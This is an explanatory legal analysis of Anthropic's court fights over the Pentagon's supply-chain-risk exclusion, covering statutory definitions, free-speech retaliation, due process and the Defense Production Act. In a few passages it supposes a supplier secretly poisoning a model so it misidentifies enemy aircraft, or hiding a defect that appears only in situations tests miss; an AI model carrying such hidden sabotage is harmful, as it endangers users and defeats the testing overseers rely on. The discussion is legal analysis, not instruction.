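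That reasoning is sound but omits that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides whether to install it. If Anthropic trained the next Claude to refuse military work, the testers would probably notice, and the Pentagon could keep the old model while it found another supplier. The danger is greater if the change appears only in rare situations that the tests miss. Such a change would be a hidden defect, however, and Anthropic's open insistence on two contractual limits is poor evidence that the company would create one.

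The D.C. Circuit also relied on its finding that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks "on more than one occasion." The CDC incident shows that this can happen, although it involved the commercial version of Claude. The court added that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Under the majority's reasoning, this uncertainty counts against Anthropic even if the company was only asking a question.

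Judge Lin wanted evidence that Hegseth had actually weighed less intrusive measures, but the majority was satisfied that he had a sensible reason to reject them. It held that he could make "a clean break" and avoid a slow, expensive inquiry into every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor. It owed the Pentagon "more deference" because the question involved national security. The two statutes word the requirement almost identically, so the courts seem to disagree about how closely a judge should review the decision.

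The majority was also lenient about notice. Hegseth had cited urgency to skip the advance warning that section 4713 normally requires. According to its brief, Anthropic (2026) received a notice on March 4 but did not get the determination itself until March 19. It then responded, and Hegseth denied reconsideration on June 3. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had by then made its case to the department and lost. An agency could take this as permission to exclude a provider before hearing from it, at least if the agency eventually holds a real reconsideration.

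The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Anthropic's statutory victory in California still has little practical effect inside the Pentagon, because Hegseth can reach the same systems, and more, through section 4713. Congress also barred other courts from reviewing section 4713 exclusions, so no other appeals court can adopt a different reading in such a case. Anthropic won its free speech and due process claims in California but lost them in Washington.

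### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson concluded that section 4713 did not authorize the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that she therefore did not need to decide the free-speech claim. Clearinghouse wrongly states that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition.

Henderson's argument rests on the common rule of interpretation that a word in a list takes some of its meaning from the words around it. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." Congress also linked "manipulate" to the other terms with "or otherwise," which suggests that the word covers the same kind of conduct. Henderson therefore read it to cover "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She found support in the legislative history, which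 she read as showing concern about "nefarious actors."

A reasonable reply based on the text is that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb in the list, so it evidently knew how to require malice when it wanted to. It also included "extract data," which a company can do openly and for innocent reasons. Although Congress had the older statute as a model, it replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate." Lawyers often infer from such changes that Congress wanted a different result.

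But the changes do not necessarily make motive irrelevant. Congress may have written "any person" because an agency that finds tampered equipment often cannot tell who tampered with it, or because a criminal gang or a corrupt employee can do the same damage as a foreign state. It may have used "manipulate" to cover subtle tampering that leaves a system working. Both explanations fit a law about supply-chain security better than the idea that Congress was regulating license terms without mentioning them.

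Henderson's argument about the consequences of the majority's definition is even stronger. She wrote that, under this definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Every AI developer arranges its product skillfully, and the leading ones train their models to decline some requests. She described the choice facing Anthropic's likely replacement as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

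The majority could answer that meeting the definition is only the first step. An agency head must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would suffice, and the company can challenge the decision in court. These safeguards would protect suppliers better if the majority had examined Hegseth's findings more closely.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argued that the ruling turned a protection against foreign espionage into a tool for pressuring contractors. The association had filed a brief supporting Anthropic and its members sell to the government, so it has an interest in a narrow reading. But Henderson identified the same consequence from the text of the opinion.

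### Four suppliers under the two definitions

The table applies Judge Lin's reading of section 3252 and the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of section 4713 to four kinds of supplier. It covers only the statutes' definitions, not the other findings an agency would have to make. The answers are interpretations, since neither court ruled on these categories in general.

| Supplier | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
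|---|---|---|
| States its limits openly and has no access after delivery | No | Unclear for a single delivery, probably yes if the agency needs new versions |
| Openly trains refusals into its next version | No | Yes |
| Licenses ordinary software with one forbidden use | No | Probably not if the limit is only in the contract, probably yes if the software enforces it |
| Secretly sabotages its product | Yes | Yes |

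Anthropic described itself as a supplier that states its limits openly and has no access to a model after delivery. If the Pentagon bought one version of a model and never wanted another, the majority's reasoning about future training would not apply. The contract might forbid autonomous attacks, but the model would work the same way whether or not an officer obeyed it. The majority might still point to refusals already trained into that version. In practice the military will want updates, which is why lack of access did not protect Anthropic.

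The difference between the statutes is clearest when a developer trains refusals into its next model. If the developer told the Pentagon in writing that the model would refuse to select human targets, Judge Lin would probably see an open product decision that the Pentagon can test and reject. The majority would see a person controlling a product's design so that it denies a function, even with the warning.

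The majority's reading applies no matter which function the developer withholds, so training a model to refuse help with a nerve agent also counts as denying a function. The definition therefore probably covers every leading AI vendor the Pentagon now uses, and those vendors are safe only because officials do not want to exclude them.

An ordinary software licensor might sell a mapping program under a license that forbids its use in weapons. If a soldier uses the program for targeting anyway, the licensor can sue for breach, but it has not changed how the program works. It is hard to call the licensor's conduct manipulation, even in the majority's neutral sense, although Henderson feared that the majority's definition would also cover enforcing contractual restrictions.

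If the licensor instead builds in a lock that disables the targeting feature, the definition seems to fit, because the lock blocks one of the program's functions. The definition would also seem to fit a program that stops working when the customer's subscription runs out, though Congress surely did not think of subscription software as a supply-chain risk in 2018. The definition alone would not prevent an agency from trying to exclude such a vendor, but the agency could hardly show that the exclusion was necessary for national security.

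Both statutes clearly cover a supplier that secretly poisons a model so that it misidentifies enemy aircraft. The company would probably count as an "adversary" under section 3252 even if it were American, because Judge Lin focused on covert hostile acts and did not limit the term to foreigners. But a careful saboteur is hard to identify before the attack, because it looks much like an honest vendor and may well accept every contract term. Lin's demand for an articulable basis could therefore let some saboteurs through. The majority's reading avoids that problem, but it also covers companies that have openly said what their products will not do.

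### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic petitioned for en banc review on October 13. The panel's use of dictionary definitions is an obvious point to challenge. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the record of Congress's deliberations suggests it had different threats in mind from the one the Pentagon described. He acknowledged that such records do not settle a case on their own, and some judges give them very little weight. But Henderson's argument relies on the neighboring words in the list, so the full court could side with her on the text alone.

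The court can rehear the case only if a majority of its active judges vote to do so. If they do, the panel's judgment would normally lose its effect, but Hegseth's exclusion would stay in force unless the court also suspended it. If they decline, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

The petition was still undecided when Morse wrote about it on November 20. Until a court rules otherwise, any agency head who wants to exclude a provider for training its models to refuse requests can cite the panel's reading of section 4713.

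## Declining a product versus punishing a company

The US Constitution does not require the government to buy from anyone, but it limits what officials can do to a supplier they have fallen out with. The First Amendment bars them from penalizing a company for protected speech, and the Fifth bars them from labeling it a security threat and excluding it from public contracts without giving it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, relied on this distinction at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government, he said that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, officials could just not buy it, and did not need to issue a declaration that damaged the company's reputation.

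Some of the government's supporters accept much of this. Thayer, who sided with the Pentagon in both cases, wrote that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business."

Anthropic's refusal is hard to separate from its speech because Amodei's statement of February 26 contained both. He refused a contract term and explained to the public why he thought the Pentagon was wrong to want it. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued that punishing a company for refusing to be complicit in something is not automatically punishing it for speech. The courts therefore had to decide whether the government had reacted to the refusal or the explanation.

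### The retaliation test

A company that sues for retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Under the Ninth Circuit's version of the test, which Judge Lin applied, the speech need only be "a substantial motivating factor." The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

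Suppose a city cancels a caterer's contract a week after the owner criticizes the mayor, and the owner sues. If inspectors found rats in the kitchen and the city always cancels contracts over rats, the city should win. If inspectors found rats at five caterers and the city canceled only the critic's contract, it will probably lose.

| Step | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Protected speech | Yes, Anthropic's public and private explanations of its limits | Yes, its advocacy on the safe use of AI |
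| Adverse action | Yes | Yes |
| Causation | Yes, the speech was a substantial motivating factor | No, the cause was the refusal of a contract term |
| Same action without the speech | No | No need to decide |

Government lawyers told Lin that no speech was at issue, because Anthropic had only been negotiating a contract. She disagreed, citing *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public union's bargaining over pay and benefits as speech on a matter of great public concern. The D.C. Circuit also held that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy.

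Both courts readily found adverse action, and in California the government did not dispute it. Lin cited a brief in which 38 people who work in AI warned that the measures would chill "professional debate" among those best placed to understand the technology.

### What caused the exclusion

Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's statement, and both attacked Anthropic's opinions. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY," and Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling." Both also accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took the accusation to refer to public pressure, since the private talks had been respectful and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change vendors. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation*, had expected in March that their posts would help the company's claim.

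Michael's memorandum was more direct evidence. He wrote that Anthropic was using the talks for its own public relations and engaging in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin concluded that Michael had raised the company's risk level "principally" for these reasons. This somewhat overstates the role of the press, which was only one of the four reasons Michael gave. But speech can be a substantial motivating factor without being the main one, and officials rarely write that a company's dealings with the press made it a greater security risk.

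The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found no sign of this, since the limits had been in place for two years and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern until newspapers reported the dispute. She also noted that the government's theory of secret tampering applied whatever the contract said, so the refusal alone could hardly explain the designation.

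Both sides also cited the continued negotiations. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have stopped talking after Anthropic's public statements if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, partly because Michael wrote that a deal was "very close" the day after Hegseth signed the formal finding. She thought the Pentagon would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company, which fits retaliation better than fear of sabotage.

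The D.C. Circuit majority looked at a longer period. In passages that Reason reprinted, Judge Katsas noted that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025 and gave it the $200 million agreement. After Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only when the talks failed. Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual." He did not defend Hegseth's "pungent" language, but he read the post as a complaint about a supplier that had refused an essential term.

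Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 is probably the best evidence for the majority. Amodei had already published his essay and discussed the subject with the New York Times, but he could apparently still have avoided the designation by signing before the deadline. The ultimatum seems better evidence of Hegseth's thinking than the theory his lawyers offered in a brief months later. But it does not explain why the penalty for refusing was a security designation instead of the loss of a contract.

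### Why the courts disagreed

Differences between the two courts' records explain little of the split. Both courts had Hegseth's post and Michael's memorandum. Lin also relied on Michael's "very close" email, and the D.C. Circuit had Hegseth's later decision to deny reconsideration, but neither document seems important enough to have changed the result.

The courts were also reviewing different acts, which explains more of the difference between their rulings. The D.C. Circuit considered only the section 4713 exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the government agreed that she should view the measures as a whole. A refusal to license software for autonomous weapons is a plausible reason to keep that software out of the military, but a poor reason to ban it at the agency that regulates nuclear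 power plants. Even so, Lin held that the section 3252 designation was retaliatory too, and Hegseth had signed that designation on the same day as the section 4713 finding, for much the same reasons.

Deference probably mattered less here than on the statutory questions. The Pentagon has no special expertise about its own officials' motives, and Katsas presented his finding on causation as a plain reading of the record.

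Two other differences seem more important. Lin asked whether the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon during the dispute, while the majority asked mainly whether it had punished the company's general advocacy on AI. Years of tolerance for general advocacy are weak evidence of how Hegseth would react to a public quarrel with him. The courts also assigned the burden of proof differently, which can decide a case when officials have mixed motives. After finding that speech was a substantial factor, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway, while the majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

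Both courts sounded surer than the evidence allows, and neither heard Hegseth or Michael testify at a trial. Lin granted summary judgment, which a judge may do only if no reasonable factfinder could reach a different conclusion, but a month later two appellate judges did so on largely the same documents. The appellate majority could "discern no causal connection" between the company's speech and its exclusion, although Michael had listed the company's behavior in the press among his reasons.

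### The Pickering test

The First Amendment restricts the government less when it acts as an employer or a customer. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for a letter to a newspaper criticizing how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court weighed the teacher's interest in speaking on a public matter against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and ruled for the teacher. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this balancing to contractors in the case of a trash hauler for a Kansas county who had criticized its commissioners.

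Under *Pickering*, a contractor must show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that the speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the government's adverse action. The government can respond that it would have taken the same action without the speech. It can also admit that it acted because of the speech and argue that its needs as a manager outweigh the contractor's rights. For example, an agency could probably drop an advertising firm that publicly ridiculed the campaign it was supposed to run.

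Lin held that the *Pickering* test did not apply, because the government had used its power as a sovereign and not just as a customer. It had barred Anthropic from every agency and told private companies to stop dealing with the company. She also thought officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic to influence other AI developers. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that *Pickering* covers only decisions to keep or end contracts, according to Parloff's live blog, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

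She then applied the test anyway and reached the same result. Anthropic had spoken about the proper limits on government use of AI, which is a matter of public concern even when it arises in a contract negotiation. She took the government's interest in national security seriously, but the measures went far beyond what a hypothetical risk of tampering could justify. Officials had also acted as if they did not believe the risk was real. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the ground that it was essential to national security, and the White House later discussed working with the company on Mythos.

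Earlier in 2026, the Ninth Circuit had found that hostile remarks in talking points did not make an executive order retaliatory, because the government would have issued the order anyway. Lin said that case was different because Trump and Hegseth had put the hostile language in the orders themselves.

Lin's conclusion under *Pickering* depends heavily on how broad the measures were. If Hegseth had only excluded Claude from military systems, the government could have argued more convincingly that commanders need software they can rely on. The government's lawyer made the claim harder to accept by being "reticent to offer" a yes or no when Lin asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, which she thought they clearly could not do.

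### Notice and the Hesai precedent

Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a company claiming that the government violated its right to due process by damaging its reputation must show that it also lost a legal right. The doctrine comes from *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief had posted notices in liquor stores forbidding sales to a woman because of her drinking. The Supreme Court held that she should have had notice and a hearing, and later explained that the posting had both disgraced her and taken away a right that everyone else in town had. For a supplier, the equivalent is the right to compete for government contracts like anyone else, so it does not have to show that it was entitled to win one.

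The D.C. Circuit applied this doctrine on August 18, 2026, to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that help cars judge distance. The Pentagon had put Hesai on its public list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024. That October, the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately relisted the company without first showing Hesai the evidence. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Pentagon should have disclosed its unclassified evidence and let Hesai respond before making the decision final.

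Garcia rejected national security as a general excuse for skipping this step. The Pentagon needed a "particularized" reason why advance notice would do harm. The Pentagon suggested that companies might hide their ties to foreign governments, but Hesai had been on the list for months and already had that incentive. Hesai also did not have to prove that its answer would have changed the outcome, because the court could not assume that it would have made no difference.

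Lin relied on *Hesai* nine days later. Hegseth had officially labeled Anthropic an adversary and made it ineligible for work it could previously compete for. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but by then Lin's injunction was protecting it. The lack of notice also plainly mattered, because Anthropic could have answered Michael's main fear with a letter explaining that it had no access to deployed models. Secrecy didn't prevent the government from giving notice, since it later filed its entire record on the public docket.

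Lin saw no emergency, because the Pentagon controls when it installs a new model and so had time to exchange letters about its concerns over future versions. She did not hold that every section 3252 designation requires advance notice, since some targets have no due-process rights and some threats are urgent.

A D.C. Circuit panel normally has to follow an earlier panel's decision, so *Hesai* should have helped Anthropic even more in Washington. But the majority rejected the due-process claim. According to Bot Mutiny, it held that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to exclude the company first, then give it notice and hear its side.

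The cases do differ. The law behind the Chinese list does not mention urgent action, while section 4713 expressly allows an agency to delay notice for an urgent security interest. Claude was also running on classified networks during a war, whereas Hesai was on an annual list. The D.C. Circuit had already given the war great weight in April, when it declined to suspend the exclusion. Clearinghouse recounts that the court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI in an active conflict.

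But the urgency is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's timetable. He allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude for up to six months, and he could have sent Anthropic his reasons when he threatened the designation, three days before announcing it. The best reply is that replacing software safely takes time even when the danger is urgent, and an immediate exclusion at least stops new projects from depending on the software. The D.C. Circuit called the meaning of an urgent interest a "novel and difficult" question in its April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprinted.

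The two decisions also treat harmless error differently. In *Hesai*, the court presumed that a missing chance to respond might have mattered. In Anthropic's case, the majority excused any error because Hegseth had denied reconsideration in June. His denial was some evidence of how he would respond, and the court had no such evidence in *Hesai*. But it is weak evidence, because Hegseth had announced in February that "this decision is final," and an official who has said so in public is unlikely to reverse himself. Anthropic had argued that the June decision could not make up for the lack of process beforehand, as MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* reported.

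Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the skipped notice one of the four main arguments in its petition for rehearing and claimed that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's precedent. *Hesai* is an obvious candidate for that precedent. The claimed conflict may help Anthropic more than its free-speech argument will, since appeals courts rehear cases partly to keep their panels' decisions consistent.

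### The president's order to every agency

Agencies began obeying Trump's post within hours. The GSA suspended Claude on USAi, the AI platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. The following week, the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

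Anthropic sued these agencies under 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), which forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order without legal authority. Government lawyers described the removals as "internal IT housekeeping," merely a choice among optional AI models. Lin rejected this description because one agency after another had said it was carrying out the president's order. She had already found that order retaliatory and in breach of due process, so the agencies' own orders were not "authorized by law."

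The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sorted the agencies by how far they had gone.

| Conduct | Agencies | Section 558 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered an end to use | Treasury, State, Energy, Homeland Security, GSA, Office of Personnel Management, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Federal Housing Finance Agency, the Pentagon | Violation |
| Took interim steps | Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA | No violation, because Anthropic had not shown a final decision |
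| Took no relevant action | Social Security Administration, Federal Reserve Board, National Endowment for the Arts, Executive Office of the President | No violation |

Anthropic still won its free-speech and due-process claims against the agencies that took interim steps. The section 558 ruling depends on those constitutional findings, so if the Ninth Circuit reversed them, it would probably reverse that ruling too.

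Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. It argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution let a president order every agency to drop a supplier. But the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding the authority a statute gives him. Anthropic had cited four purchasing statutes in passing but had not sued under any of them. Lin therefore ruled that Anthropic had not proved its claim, but did not hold that presidents have this power.

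### What the California court ordered

Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The government had asked her to return them to the Pentagon for correction and leave them in force meanwhile, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's listing. She refused because the errors went beyond procedure, and because the government had shown no harm from her preliminary injunction in the five months it had been in effect.

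Setting aside the Pentagon's actions did not affect Trump's order, so Lin also granted a permanent injunction against the agencies that had carried it out. The president was not a defendant, and the injunction does not bind him personally. Lin denied the government's request for a seven-day pause.

CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* described the ruling as barring measures meant to cut the company off from the federal government. The ruling restored Anthropic's right to compete for civilian work and contractors' freedom to deal with it, but did not guarantee it any customers. Any agency may still end its contract with Anthropic for its own lawful reasons. The ruling left the section 4713 exclusion in place, so Anthropic remained shut out of the Pentagon.

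### Three ways to stop buying

If an agency lets its Claude contract expire without public comment because Anthropic will not accept an "any lawful use" term, both courts would almost certainly allow it. The agency has a business reason, has not damaged the company's reputation and has left it free to bid again. The answer changes if the official's real reason was an article in which Amodei criticized the president. *Umbehr* involved a county that blocked the renewal of a critic's contract. But Anthropic would rarely learn the reason, so staying silent also protects officials who are retaliating.

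If the official declines to renew and also calls Anthropic arrogant and "woke" on social media, the company still has no due-process claim, because it has lost no legal right. The insults would matter mainly as evidence of motive. Dorf on Law called the real posts "essentially admissions" that the administration disliked what Anthropic expressed. Lin would probably apply *Pickering* to a decision this narrow, and the government would have a good defense if it refused to renew with every vendor that rejected the term. That defense would largely fail if the government renewed with a quieter company that kept the same restrictions. The D.C. Circuit majority would probably disregard the insults as long as the official also mentioned the contract term.

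A government-wide ban is the hardest of these to defend. Presidents have long set purchasing policy by executive order. A general rule that agencies buy only models with "any lawful use" terms would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because any company could comply by changing its terms. But Trump named one company and ordered agencies, including those with no military role, never to do business with it again. Even without the insults, such an order takes away the right to compete that *Hesai* protects, so the company should normally get notice and a chance to respond first. The D.C. Circuit has not ruled on Trump's order, and its opinion on the Pentagon's supply chain gives no reason why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to stop using Claude.

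## Compelling supply under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government order a company to supply it, whereas an agency that drops a provider gives up the provider's model. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic on February 24, 2026, but never did, so no court has decided whether such an order can override a usage restriction.

### The priority and allocation powers

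Congress passed the Act in the first months of the Korean War, when the government wanted metal and weapons faster than it could get them through ordinary purchasing. Both powers relevant here are in Title I.

Under the priority power, the president may require a company to perform a defense contract before its other work. To assure that priority, he may also "require acceptance and performance" of the contract by anyone he finds capable of performing it, according to the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. Under the allocation power, he may divide materials, services and facilities among users in such a way and "upon such conditions" as he thinks the national defense needs.

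Suppose a factory makes 1,000 chips a month and has sold them all. If the Pentagon places a priority order for 200 chips, the factory must fill that order first, but it chooses which other customers wait. An allocation order would let officials divide the supply themselves, for example by giving 200 chips to the Pentagon, 300 to hospitals and none to makers of game consoles.

To issue a priority order, the president need only consider the contract necessary or appropriate for the national defense and the company capable of performing it. He does not have to declare an emergency. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would disrupt civilian supply badly enough to cause hardship. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research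 Service, 2026) describes the scarcity and hardship findings as a condition of every use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market, so an order for a single copy of Claude would not need them.

Presidents have delegated most of their authority to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial products and lets the Pentagon place its own priority orders. A Commerce official must sign any allocation order, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Hegseth could therefore have sent Anthropic a priority order himself, but he would have needed the Commerce Department to issue an allocation order.

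A person who willfully disobeys a Title I order can be imprisoned for up to a year or fined up to $10,000. The fine would hardly matter to a company with $14 billion in revenue, but its executives would presumably worry about prison. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order, and a company that defied the court could face much larger penalties for contempt.

The Act also protects companies that obey. If Anthropic delayed a bank's service to serve the Pentagon first, the bank could not collect damages for the delay. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas relied on this rule after it delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War. In 1976 an appeals court held that the rule covered even informal government requests for priority. A company keeps the protection even if a court later strikes down the order it obeyed. But the government does not have to make up the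 company's losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had produced the herbicide Agent Orange under such orders sought reimbursement for what they later paid to settle veterans' claims, and the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse them.

### How a rated order works

Officials use the priority power by placing rated orders under part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. For example, if the Pentagon wanted a new version of Claude by March 1, it would write an order with a priority rating, that delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the order is "certified for national defense use."

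The two rating levels are DO and DX. SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a chipmaker's guide to the rules, explains that DO orders take priority over all unrated work, and DX orders take priority over both. Among orders with the same rating, the earlier one comes first.

Anthropic would have to answer a rated order within a set number of working days, or within hours in some emergencies. It would have to refuse if it could not deliver on time, or if delivery would interfere with an earlier rated order of equal or higher rank. Otherwise it would have to accept, and it could not charge more or set worse terms than it does for comparable unrated orders. It would also pass the rating on to its suppliers, so an order for Claude could move Anthropic ahead of other customers for the servers it rents from Amazon.

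A company may also refuse a rated order on five optional grounds listed in section 700.13(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). The second column is an interpretation of how they apply to Claude.

| Ground for refusal | Applied to Claude |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not or cannot meet the seller's regular terms of sale or payment | Arguable if the Pentagon rejects the usage policy |
| The company does not supply the item or perform the service | Strong for a retrained model, arguable for the same model without restrictions |
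| The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | No for Claude, possibly yes for an unreleased model that a developer uses in-house |
| The buyer makes the item itself and is not the US government | No for an order directly from the Pentagon |
| Acceptance would violate another Commerce rule or order under the Act or related statutes | Unlikely |

The first ground fits Anthropic's position fairly well. Anthropic kept its two limits in every version of the usage policy it gave the Pentagon. If those limits count as "regularly established terms of sale," the company could reject an order from a buyer that would not accept them.

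A government lawyer could answer that "terms of sale or payment" means commercial matters such as price, credit and delivery. The lawyer could add that Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions for this customer, so its terms were evidently negotiable. The regulation does not settle the point. But the optional grounds apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce," so the department could direct Anthropic to accept. The company would then have to argue that the Act itself does not let officials impose a buyer's terms on a seller.

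### Expiry and renewal

Title I is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed it a few months at a time. In December 2025, Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law signed on September 2 then moved it to December 11 (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Title I was therefore still in force in the first week of December 2026, but it was due to expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

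The protection from liability does not expire, so a company that obeyed an order before the deadline would stay protected. After a lapse, the Pentagon could probably still place some priority orders for the armed forces under the Selective Service Act of 1948.

The September renewal did not address AI. Its text, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), is a single sentence that replaces one date with another.

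A longer bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 30, 2031. Its sponsors introduced it on February 25, the day after Hegseth's threat, though they had presumably written it earlier. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0, but in mid-August there was still no Senate version. The main changes that the Congressional Research Service lists do not concern AI specifically, but one would affect a dispute like Anthropic's. It would let the president use the priority power only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, and a dispute over contract terms is none of these. The limit might not constrain a determined president for long, since he declares national emergencies himself and dozens are already in effect.

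A narrower bill from March, H.R. 8053, would add a subcommittee on emerging technology to the interagency committee that deals with the Act, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8053* (2026). The bill would not change what the president can order. Members of Congress argued more sharply about AI and the Act a few years earlier, when President Biden used it to make developers report on their models.

### Past use

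During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. Presidents have hardly used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, whom *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites. Baker described the power's broad wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching."

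The priority power, by contrast, is routine. The Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, and most suppliers are glad of the business. In January 2001, however, President Clinton and then President Bush used the Act to make unwilling gas companies keep selling to a California utility that was close to bankruptcy.

In March 2020 President Trump ordered General Motors, which did not normally make ventilators, to produce them for COVID-19 patients. GM was already preparing to do so with a ventilator maker, and it signed a contract for 30,000 instead of going to court. Trump and Biden also used the Act to direct vaccines, test kits and medical supplies to domestic needs.

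Biden first applied the Act to AI in an October 2023 executive order. He used Title VII, which lets the government collect information from industry, to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, safety tests and model parameters. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that the companies would soon start submitting safety test results. Republicans called the requirement overreach, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

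Biden's order makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But it offers little support for a Title I order, because developers only had to describe what they had made, not make particular products or sell to particular buyers.

### The existing model, ahead of other customers

To compel an AI provider under the Defense Production Act, the government must show that a model is a material or service the Act covers and that officials can order the company to accept a contract for it. Depending on the order, the government may also have to show that officials can override the seller's terms, demand a changed product, or both. Rozenshtein mainly distinguishes an order for the same model on changed terms from an order for a retrained model.

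If the Pentagon orders Claude on Anthropic's usual terms and asks only to be served before other customers, its case depends on just the first two premises. Anthropic could object that Congress had heavy industry in mind, and that a model, as a file of numbers, is not a material. But the Act defines materials to include products and technical information, and the Pentagon regularly uses rated orders for software and IT services.

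On the second premise, Anthropic could point out that the president may require a company to accept orders only to assure their priority, which might limit him to the kinds of orders the company already takes. But Anthropic had been supplying Claude for Pentagon use through its partners for about a year.

Rozenshtein calls the government's authority to issue priority orders well established, and Anthropic would almost certainly lose a challenge to one. But a priority order would not have helped Hegseth, because the military already had Claude and the order would have supplied it under the same usage policy. The power is more useful for obtaining scarce hardware. For example, it could help the NSA, which reportedly lacked recent Nvidia chips, get them before other buyers.

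### The same model without the contractual limits

Hegseth was probably demanding the same Claude without Anthropic's two limits, and that demand depends on the third premise. The government would say this is the same product because none of the model's parameters would need to change. Anthropic would say its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer anyone Claude without them.

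Anthropic's argument is more plausible than it may sound. A film studio may sell a film on disc for home viewing but refuse to license it for television. The recording is the same, but most people in the business would call the disc and the television license different products. The government could reply that a studio's limits protect its income from other sales, while Anthropic's limits concern what the army does with something it has paid for.

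The government could try a rated order first. The provider could then reject it on the terms-of-sale ground, and the government would probably need a direction from Commerce to overcome that objection. Or the government could use the allocation power, whose text includes the phrase "upon such conditions." Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought that neither side had "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein agreed but suggested that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

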